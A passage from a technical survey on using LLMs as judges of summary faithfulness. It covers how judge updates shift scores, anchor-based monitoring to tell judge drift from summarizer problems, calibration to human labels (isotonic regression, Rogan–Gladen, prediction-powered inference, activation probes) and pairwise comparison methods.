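The versions may differ because newer models know more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This reduced the differences very little, and a list of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect.

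They propose checking a new judge on a small set of texts before using it, with about 200 calls to the models. The check covers three questions in a fixed order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of the results, or does the judge barely separate sound texts from flawed ones? If so, do not use it.
2. Do the two versions agree on the order less than either version agrees with itself on a second run? If so, score the old texts again with the new judge, or keep the old one.
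3. Do more than 10% of the texts cross the pass mark? If so, adjust the scores using the sample.

With these thresholds fixed, they tried the check on an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of the sample crossed the boundary, so the check indicated that an adjustment was needed. When they scored the larger set, 33% of the proposals crossed the boundary. The adjustment reduced this to 19%, so about one decision in five would still differ from the new judge's.

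The three categories overlap more in practice than in the formula. Under the second question, even Qwen's update counts as a change of order, because its two versions agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself. Zhang and Yang also found that, for both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line correction fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed, so the correction can make the average right while leaving most individual scores wrong.

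### Did the summaries change or the judge?

A company that uses a judge through a provider's service may not know when the judge has changed, because the provider can update the model without notice. If the average faithfulness score of the company's summaries falls, the summarizer may have got worse or the judge may have got stricter.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes a change in the judge from a problem in the summarizer by using anchors, a set of texts with human labels. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor mixed in with the new summaries. The anchors and their labels never change, so a problem in the summarizer cannot affect their scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

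Testing for a change after every new score would normally cause many false alarms, because each test is another chance to be misled by noise. Li avoids this with a method based on betting. Let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ its human label, both from 0 to 1. The gap is rescaled to $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, and $g_0$ is its average at the start. A bet that the judge has become stricter begins with a stake of 1, and each anchor multiplies the stake by

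$$1 + \lambda (g_0 - g)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the expected factor is exactly 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 80 is at most 1 in 80, however long the monitoring lasts. Four criteria and two directions make eight bets, so the chance that any of them raises a false alarm is at most 10%. If the judge becomes 0.2 stricter and $\lambda$ is 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.1 on average, and the stake passes 80 after about 46 anchors.

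A separate monitor raises an alarm when the scores of new summaries fall. If this alarm comes first, the system waits for a set number of further summaries before attributing the drop to the summarizer, in case the anchors show that the judge has changed.

Li tested the method on assistant answers and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts that people had rated for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items. In one experiment the judge changed because its prompt became stricter, which lowered its accuracy scores by 0.097 and its overall scores by 0.230. With a waiting period of 300 items, the verdicts on the summaries were:

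| What changed | "Nothing" | "Summarizer" | "Judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Summarizer | 2 | 56 | 2 |
| Judge | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The bottom row counts as correct because the method is designed to attribute the problem to the judge when both alarms go off close together. A company therefore still has to check the summarizer after it has dealt with the judge.

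A real change of model was harder to detect. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the accuracy scores by only 0.031 and the scores on the four criteria by at most 0.071. The method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs and never attributed it to the summarizer. Half of the detections took more than 555 items, or about 111 anchor scores. Li points out that the lack of false attributions is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor for the summarizer only reacts to falling scores and this change raised them.

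The method is unreliable with too few anchors. With only 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 items, it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 of 60 runs. When the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25 and the waiting period was shortened, it wrongly attributed the drop to the summarizer in 58 of 60 runs, because the scores of new summaries triggered an alarm long before the anchors did. By comparison, a conventional statistical test that Li repeated after each anchor score gave a false alarm in 67% of the runs where nothing had changed.

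The bets concern the average gap between judge and labels, so they are suited to detecting a change of origin. They could miss a judge that became stricter with weak summaries and more lenient with strong ones, as Gemma did with proposals, because the average gap could stay nearly the same. Anchors could reveal such a change, but only if the evaluator compared their order or examined weak and strong summaries separately.

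### When a trained detector changes

A trained classifier avoids some of these problems. Vectara's HHEM scores a summary against its source from 0 (very likely a hallucination) to 1 (very consistent with the source). It needs no prompt, and anyone who downloads the open version can keep using it unchanged.

A new version can still reverse a verdict. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a short text about the film *Boyhood* that does not name its director or writers. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. Version 1.0 scored this pair at 0.98 and version 2.1 at 0.26, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the verdict changes from faithful to hallucinated. The newer score is right, because the source supports neither addition. Vectara chose the example to demonstrate the improvement, so most scores probably changed less.

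Vectara also argues that LLM judges are less stable than its classifier. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on the RAGTruth benchmark with the same prompt template as the RAGTruth paper, but their precision and recall were nearly swapped compared with the paper's figures. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between. That is possible, but mixing up the labels and the verdicts when calculating the results would also swap precision and recall. Vectara did not test its explanation by running an old and a new version of the same model, and it has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the classifier.

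Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks LLMs by how often they hallucinate in summaries, has changed both its detector and the documents that the LLMs summarize. It started in late 2023 with version 1.0 of the detector, which could process only 512 tokens at a time. In 2024, Vectara switched to version 2.1, which could handle longer texts and, according to Vectara, detected hallucinations more accurately. A rise or fall in a model's hallucination rate at that point could therefore come from the change of detector alone.

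In late 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some up to 32,000 tokens long, and added technical, legal and medical texts. The new instructions for writing the summaries limit each one to 20% of the article's length and forbid inference, which faithfulness normally allows. The detector is Vectara's commercial version of HHEM, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

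Hallucination rates on the new leaderboard were much higher than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Vectara attributes the rise to harder documents, and rates were higher for long and complex articles. But the documents and the instructions changed together, so a model's higher rate doesn't show how much each change contributed, and it isn't evidence that the model became less faithful.

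## Mapping judge scores onto human labels

An evaluator who has human labels for a sample of summaries can use them to correct the judge. The evaluator can replace each score with the average human verdict on summaries that received it, or correct only an overall figure such as a pass rate. The evaluator can also put the labels into the judge's prompt, or use them to train a second model that takes the judge's internal state as input.

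### Isotonic regression

Suppose people have labeled 200 summaries as faithful or unfaithful, 50 at each of the judge's scores from 2 to 5. They call 30% of the 2s faithful, 50% of the 3s, 45% of the 4s and 90% of the 5s. The simplest correction would replace each score with the percentage of summaries at that score that people called faithful, but then a summary with a 4 would rank below one with a 3. With 50 summaries per score, that 5-point difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily be chance.

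Isotonic regression rules out such reversals. Of all the sets of values that never fall as the judge's score rises, it finds the one closest to the observed shares, measured by squared distance. The usual algorithm works upwards from the lowest score:

1. The share rises from 0.30 to 0.50 between the 2s and the 3s, so both values stand for now.
2. It falls from 0.50 to 0.45 between the 3s and the 4s. The algorithm merges the two groups and gives both their average, 0.475. If the groups had different sizes, it would use a weighted average.
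3. The merged value has to be at least as high as the value below it. It is, since 0.475 is more than 0.30. If the share for the 2s had been 0.48, they would have joined the merged group too.
4. The share for the 5s is higher than 0.475, so it stays at 0.90.

| Judge's score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that people call faithful | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Calibrated score | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.90 |

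Each new score is the share of faithful summaries in its group, so the scores are calibrated on this sample by construction. They have lower resolution than the judge's original scores, because 3s and 4s now map to the same value. The bridge summary would get 0.475 whether the program recorded a 3 or a 4. If summaries scored 4 really were faithful less often than those scored 3, isotonic regression could not represent that.

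Correcting a judge that is too strict can lose resolution in another way. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three LLM judges to score medical diagnoses and corrected their scores with isotonic regression, fitted to 300 expert-panel scores of LLM diagnoses and 30 of ward doctors' diagnoses. The correction raised all the judges' scores, and since no score could exceed 5, it squeezed them into a narrower range. It also removed the average difference from the experts, as the method guarantees, and the judges then agreed with one another much more closely.

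### Calibrating a jury of judges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tried isotonic regression on Jury-on-Demand, a system with ten LLM judges. For each judge, a separate model trained on human ratings predicts how reliable that judge will be on a given text, using features such as length, readability and topic. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. When it rated how well answers were grounded in retrieved documents, its scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten.

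Li and colleagues chose the jury's size to maximize τ, which ignores the level of the scores. In an appendix, they fitted an isotonic map for each judge on each dataset and rebuilt the jury from the calibrated scores. τ rose slightly from 0.67 to 0.69 for grounded answers but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 for the completeness of summaries. The appendix has no results for the faithfulness of summaries.

A map that keeps scores in order can still change a rank correlation by creating ties. On responses from the RAGTruth benchmark, five of the ten judges gave every response the same score after calibration. One of them was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose raw scores had a τ of 0.32. Isotonic regression normally merges all scores into one value only when the human ratings don't rise with the judge's scores at all, so Li and colleagues probably also rounded the calibrated scores to whole points. Leaving them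 unrounded would preserve more resolution.

Fitting a separate map for each dataset lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's τ for completeness on all three datasets, most sharply on UniSumEval, where it fell from 0.62 to 0.54. But τ on the three datasets combined rose from 0.46 to 0.51, probably because the maps removed differences in how severely the judge scored each dataset.

### Maps that use more than the score

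Liu, Brahma and Henao fit separate maps for different kinds of text because a judge may be too lenient with one kind and too strict with another. They convert each source and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and group similar embeddings into clusters. They then run isotonic regression within each cluster. This merges some nearby scores into groups, so they connect the groups with straight lines to restore some of the differences between those scores.

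Their main experiments calibrate to another model's scores, but one small test uses human faithfulness ratings, from UniSumEval, to calibrate an LLM judge:

| | Calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Averages within bins of each cluster | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Isotonic regression within each cluster | 0.007 | 0.060 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a score and the mean human rating of summaries with that score. The squared error compares each summary's score with its own rating. Isotonic regression within clusters gave the smallest calibration error but a larger squared error than no calibration. Perhaps the clusters were so small that the maps picked up chance patterns. There was also little to gain, since the judge's scores were already within 0.02 of the human average.

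Another way to improve on a single map is to use the judge's explanation. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) trains regression models to predict human scores from the judge's score and its written reasons. Two summaries with a 4 can then receive different corrected scores, for example if the judge mentions a wrong date in one and an awkward phrase in the other. The method can therefore restore resolution and correct a wrong order, which no map from the score alone can do. On four datasets, the corrected scores consistently beat the original judge's on the measures that the regressions optimized, and were competitive with those of a larger model. The method should help most when the explanation contains more information than the score, as with the updated Mistral judge, whose written reasons still varied when its scores hardly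 did.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many evaluators only need to know what share of a system's summaries is faithful. They can correct the judge's pass rate without correcting any single verdict, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula requires two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unfaithful summaries that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true share of faithful summaries, then

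$$\text{observed pass rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

The first term covers the faithful summaries that the judge passes, and the second covers the unfaithful ones that it misses. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Cheng and colleagues' validation data for FACTS Grounding provide an example. With prompt v2, GPT-5 passed 205 of the 320 responses, a rate of 0.641. It passed 183 of the 252 faithful responses, so its sensitivity was 0.726, and failed 46 of the 68 unfaithful ones, so its specificity was 0.676. The corrected pass rate is

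$$\frac{205/320 + 46/68 - 1}{183/252 + 46/68 - 1} = 0.788$$

The corrected rate exactly matches the human pass rate, 252 out of 320, but this doesn't show that the correction works. GPT-5 passed 205 responses, 183 correctly and 22 by mistake, and the formula corrects for the judge's errors using counts from the same validation set. It would recover the human rate on that set even for a very poor judge. On any other set of responses, the corrected rate is right only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as on the validation set.

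If the judge's error rates are the same across systems, its raw pass rate can still be too high or too low. GPT-5 with prompt v2 passed too few responses on the validation set, but it would pass too many from a system only 30% of whose responses were faithful. It would pass 73% of the faithful responses and 32% of the unfaithful ones, or 44% overall. Its pass rate would be right only for a system with 54% faithful responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossover point for any judge. The raw rate is too low for systems above that point and too high for systems below it, so systems look more alike than they are.

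Correcting a score can give an impossible result when the judges' error rates don't carry over. Correcting o3's published FACTS score of 36.2 with the two new judges' average sensitivity and specificity gives a pass rate of −16%, perhaps partly because the score also counts disqualified responses as failures. For another system, the same mismatch could produce a plausible figure that was just as wrong.

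### How a weak judge adds uncertainty

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to faithfulness. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other numbers. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right)$$

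Here $p$ is the observed pass rate on $n$ new responses, $q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ is its specificity. The human labels cover $m_1$ faithful and $m_0$ unfaithful responses. Judging more responses shrinks only the first term in the large brackets. The other two come from uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and only more human labels can reduce them.

With the FACTS figures, the formula gives these results for GPT-5:

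| | Prompt v1 | Prompt v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate (human rate: 79%) | 88% | 64% |
| Sensitivity | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Specificity | 0.279 | 0.676 |
| $J$ | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Effect of one point in the raw rate on the corrected rate | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% margin with unlimited new responses | ±16 points | ±12 points |

After correction, v2 gives the more precise estimate, because its $J$ is higher.

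Even ±12 points is a wide margin, given that the 320 human labels alone estimate the pass rate of the responses they were sampled from to within ±4.5 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than using the same number of labels for a direct estimate. If the judge is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful summaries and can score an unlimited number of them, it must get at least 85% of each class right when half of the summaries are faithful, and about 93% when 90% are faithful.

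None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark. The correction did remove most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

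### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a different method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine the estimate they give. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 labeled summaries, while the judge passes 65 of the same 100 and 60% of a further 10,000. The judge was 15 points too strict on the labeled summaries, so the method adds 15 points to the judge's 60% and estimates a pass rate of 75%.

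A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's evidence a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on new summaries} - \text{judge's rate on labeled ones})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is again 75%, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is 80%, the human rate alone. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance. This $\lambda$ falls toward 0 as the judge gets worse, so a weak judge adds little information but also does little damage. Fiedler's formula gives a best $\lambda$ of about 0.29 for GPT-5 with prompt v2. Unlimited verdicts from this judge would reduce the margin of error of the 320 human labels from ±4.5 points to about ±4.2, which people could match by labeling another 43 responses.

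Prediction-powered inference also needs labels from the same system and the same kind of text as the new summaries. Suppose an evaluator reused the FACTS labels for a system whose responses were 50% faithful. If GPT-5's error rates stayed the same, it would pass 52% of the responses. The basic method would add the 15 points by which GPT-5 was too strict on the validation set and get 67%, while Rogan and Gladen's formula would give the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula for this reason.

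Their argument depends on the judge having the same error rates for every system, and Fiedler shows how badly that can fail. In one test, two LLM judges decided whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its verdicts led to these estimates:

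| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Separate error rates produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. The task was checking answers rather than summaries, and a $J$ of 0.09 is unusually low. The comparison is still a good reason to label some output from each system and measure $J$ separately for each before correcting anything.

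### Showing the judge human annotations

An evaluator can give the judge human labels as input instead of correcting its output. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* does this with a method called FaithJudge. For each summary being judged, the prompt includes other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinated passages, linked them to the relevant parts of the source and labeled them unwanted, questionable or benign. On FaithBench, these are the other nine summaries of the article.

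The table compares balanced accuracy on FaithBench with a standard FACTS prompt and with FaithJudge, leaving out the benign and questionable cases:

| Judge | FACTS prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Every judge here except the smallest Llama improved by more than 10 points. With more examples, o3-mini caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. FaithBench is deliberately difficult, so judges have unusually large room to improve on it. o3-mini gained less on summaries from RAGTruth, rising from 80.3% to 84.9%.

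The judge could learn from the examples how strict the annotators are and which mistakes a summary of that article is likely to contain. The results don't separate these two effects, and if the second is larger, annotated summaries of other articles would help much less. FaithJudge suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, where people annotate a few summaries once and the judge can then rate any number of new systems. A company that summarizes new documents every day would have no annotated summaries of them to show the judge.

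### Reading the judge's activations

A judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a text, may contain information about a problem in a summary that the score doesn't reflect. Haldar and colleagues looked for such information in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. They recorded the activations of a late layer just before the judge wrote its score. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler components called features, to turn each recording into a list of features, most of them inactive.

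Haldar and colleagues kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries that the experts had rated well, or on those they had rated badly. For consistency, this left 87 features in Gemma and 75 in Qwen. They then trained a probe, a simple regression model that predicts the median expert rating from these features, on 1,280 SummEval summaries and tested it on the other 320. These were the agreements with the experts on consistency, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

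| | Judge's stated score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.557 |

Qwen's activations predicted faithfulness much better than its stated score did, but for Gemma the stated score was better. Both differences are more than twice their standard deviation, so the choice of test summaries probably doesn't explain them. Across four criteria and two judges, Gemma's stated score for consistency was the only one that predicted better than the activations.

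The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on expert ratings and the judge was not. When Haldar and colleagues also fitted a model to the judge's own output, agreement improved but stayed below the probe's, so training on labels explains only part of the advantage. The training and test sets also share articles and summarization systems, so a probe could be detecting a system's style instead of its errors. For consistency, the probe had few bad examples to train on because most SummEval summaries are faithful. Haldar and colleagues recommend using probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score. The method only works for models whose activations are accessible.

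### Too few labels, and labels in dispute

All these methods need human labels, and a correction based on too few may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested one of the simplest maps, which multiplies the judge's scores by one number and adds another. With fewer than about 40 labeled items, the map brought no reliable benefit. Showing the judge the same items as examples worked better.

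The shortage is worse for faithfulness because errors are often rare. If 5% of summaries are unfaithful, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. If a judge catches seven of those ten, its true specificity could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten labeled examples of each kind and using the judge's errors on them to decide how many more of each to label. People may still have to read many faithful summaries to find enough unfaithful ones.

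The labels may also be disputed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports annotation errors in FaithBench and disagreement over benign and questionable cases. With FaithJudge, o3-mini judged 329 of the 750 FaithBench summaries (44%) faithful. The error-rate correction changes this to 47% if benign and questionable summaries count as faithful, and to 27% if they count as unfaithful. An evaluator therefore has to decide how to count these cases before applying the correction.

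### New texts and new judges

A correction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Li and colleagues tested this by training Jury-on-Demand on three of its four sources of summaries and then using it on the fourth. For faithfulness, it beat a fixed jury, which does not adapt to the text, on three of the four sources. On UniSumEval, for example, its τ was 0.63 against 0.53. On SummEval, however, the learned weights made the ratings worse, with a τ of 0.63 against the fixed jury's 0.68. Without human labels for the new source, no one could have detected this from the judges' scores.

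Every map also becomes invalid when the judge or its prompt changes. Correcting GPT-5's pass rate with prompt v1 using its error rates with v2 would give 139%. Fiedler points out that replacing the judge doesn't require new human labels, as long as the new judge scores the labeled summaries again. The evaluator can then fit a new map or measure new error rates, which takes some model calls. A probe also needs retraining, since another model has different activations. FaithJudge's annotations can be given to any judge without refitting, but the evaluator still has to check how accurate the new judge is with them.

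## Comparing summaries instead of scoring them

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two summaries of the same source and picks the more faithful one, so the evaluator can avoid the problem of what a score means. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) uses a short prompt that contains the passage, Summary A, Summary B and a question about which summary is more consistent with the passage. In a best-worst choice, the judge sees a larger set, often four summaries, and picks the most and least faithful. With four summaries, the two picks settle five of the six pairs, because the best summary beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle.

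### Why severity cancels out

Suppose that a judge's score is the quality of the summary minus the judge's severity, a simplified version of the Rasch model. If the judge has severity $r$ and the summaries have qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, the difference between their scores is

$$(q_A - r) - (q_B - r) = q_A - q_B$$

For example, suppose a correct bridge summary has a quality of 5 and the one with "eight months" has a quality of 3. A judge with a severity of 1 scores them 4 and 2. The difference is still 2, so the correct summary still ranks higher.

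As with average scores, this works only if the judge is equally severe with both summaries. If the severities are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the difference becomes $(q_A - q_B) - (r_A - r_B)$, and the second bracket can outweigh the first. Self-preference, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in several models, makes the severities unequal when the judge wrote one of the two summaries.

Length can have the same effect, in either direction. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias toward longer responses in prompted judges. Some evaluators skip the prompt and choose the response that a model gives the higher total log-probability. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can favor shorter responses, since every additional word lowers the total.

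Judges can also favor a summary because it copies the article's wording. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) used language models' probabilities to score a faithful and an unfaithful summary of the same article. BLOOM, an open model of the time, generally scored the faithful one higher (72% of pairs). But when the unfaithful summary consisted of sentences copied from the article, BLOOM scored the faithful one higher in only 10% of pairs. A copied sentence can be unfaithful if, for example, its "he" now seems to refer to someone else. BLOOM was not instructed to judge the summaries, so these percentages are weak evidence about current judges, though Luo and colleagues saw ChatGPT make a similar mistake.

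A small experiment in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) shows that the difference between two systems' scores can change with the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and another model answered questions that the available knowledge only partly covered. Haiku scored 0.10 higher than the other model when Haiku itself was the judge, but 0.02 lower when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers, but its extra strictness evidently did not affect both scores equally. There were only 30 cases, and the 95% interval for the 0.10 lead ran from 0.01 to 0.19, so chance could explain much of the change.

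Franzone and colleagues found comparisons to be more stable. Four LLM judges separately labeled answers to legal questions and agreed only weakly on faithfulness, with a kappa of 0.38. But when the researchers used the other judges' labels to rebuild 1,220 pairs of better and worse answers, the same answer ranked better in 92% of pairs, and the order reversed in only 1.2%. Most of these pairs contrast an answer with a refusal to answer, which is easy to judge, and nearly all the changes occurred in the remaining pairs.

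### From wins to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of many comparisons into one value per competitor. If A has the value $a$ and B has the value $b$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

The odds that A wins are therefore $e^{a-b}$, so only the difference between the values matters.

Imagine three summarizers that have each summarized the same 30 articles. For every article, a judge compares each pair of summaries:

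| Pair | Wins | Odds | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 2 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 2 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| A against C | 24 to 6 | 4 | ln 4 = 1.39 |

If C's value is 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. These values fit all three results exactly because the example is tidy. With real results, the usual method finds the values that make the observed wins most probable. Even if A and C had never been compared, the model would have predicted from the other two results that A would beat C 80% of the time.

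Being able to skip comparisons matters because $n$ summaries form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. SummEval has 16 summaries per article, which makes 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For all 100 articles, that is 24,000 calls to the judge, compared with 1,600 for scoring each summary once. Liusie and colleagues made all these comparisons and ranked the summaries by the share of comparisons they won. When the judge compares every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry values give the same order.

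Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, reduced the number of comparisons with PairS, a method based on merge sort. Merge sort splits a list into small parts, sorts them, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the top summaries of two sorted parts. Sorting 16 summaries takes at most 49 comparisons. The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. LLM judges sometimes violate this rule, so a second version of PairS keeps both possible orders when the judge is unsure and continues with the most probable rankings.

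### Early results on SummEval

Both papers measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with the experts' consistency ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations for ordinary scoring, for G-Eval's weighted average, and for comparison:

| Study and judge | Scoring | G-Eval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liusie: FlanT5-3B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Liusie: Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
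| Liusie: Llama 2 7B | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| PairS: Llama 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| PairS: Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| PairS: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| PairS: GPT-4 Turbo | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Comparison helped most with small models that could barely score summaries. With GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the correlation for coherence from 0.44 to 0.53 but made almost no difference for consistency. Liu and colleagues attribute the consistency result to the ratings, since 86.7% of the summaries had a 5. If two summaries both have a 5, a judge that detects a real difference between them gets no credit for it.

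### How reliably people compare summaries

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge factual consistency more reliably by comparing summaries than by rating each one. Four systems summarized the same 200 articles, 100 from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Some crowd workers rated each summary's factual consistency, while others picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries of an article.

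Tang and colleagues measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha. For the systems' overall scores they used split-half reliability, which is the correlation between the results from two separate halves of the annotations:

| Method | CNN/DM: alpha | CNN/DM: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
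| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst choice | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst choice plus size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that best-worst choice is more reliable than rating across datasets, but its advantage is clear only on CNN/DailyMail. Workers gave most of those summaries a 4 or 5, and a forced choice made them look for smaller differences. XSum's summaries varied more in faithfulness, so ratings could already separate the systems. Asking workers to rate the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale helped on both datasets.

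The split-half figures are less certain than they look because each is a correlation across only four systems. Alpha was low for every method, so even with best-worst choice the workers often disagreed about individual articles. Their choices produced a stable order of systems only when aggregated. When workers repeated the 1-to-5 task a week later, their individual ratings changed by 0.92 points on average.

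PairS gained almost nothing on consistency on SummEval, whose summaries also come from CNN/DailyMail. The two findings are compatible because Tang and colleagues measured whether people agreed with each other, while Liu and colleagues measured whether a judge's ranking matched ratings that were mostly tied.

### ContextualJudgeBench

Xu, Bansal and colleagues built a harder test for newer judges. Their ContextualJudgeBench contains 2,000 pairs of responses based on a source, and 250 of these pairs test faithfulness in summaries. Human annotations from earlier datasets determine which summary in each pair is more faithful. The judge sees every pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are some of the results, in percent:

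| Judge | Faithful summaries | Faithful answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59.2 | 84.4 |
| o3-mini | 58.0 | 76.4 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.4 | 72.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 70.4 | 83.2 |

Summaries were harder to compare than answers. Their sources were about four times as long, averaging 1,754 tokens. Many of the unfaithful answers also came from an LLM instructed to be inconsistent with the source, which may have made their errors easier to spot.

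The best result for summaries came from MiniCheck, a trained hallucination detector that scores each summary separately. It estimates the probability that the source supports each summary, and the summary with the higher probability counts as its choice. The order of the summaries can't affect MiniCheck, so it would score 50% by guessing. A prompted judge would score only 25% by guessing, because it gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders. This difference accounts for part of MiniCheck's lead, but separate scores can clearly be good enough to identify the more faithful summary.

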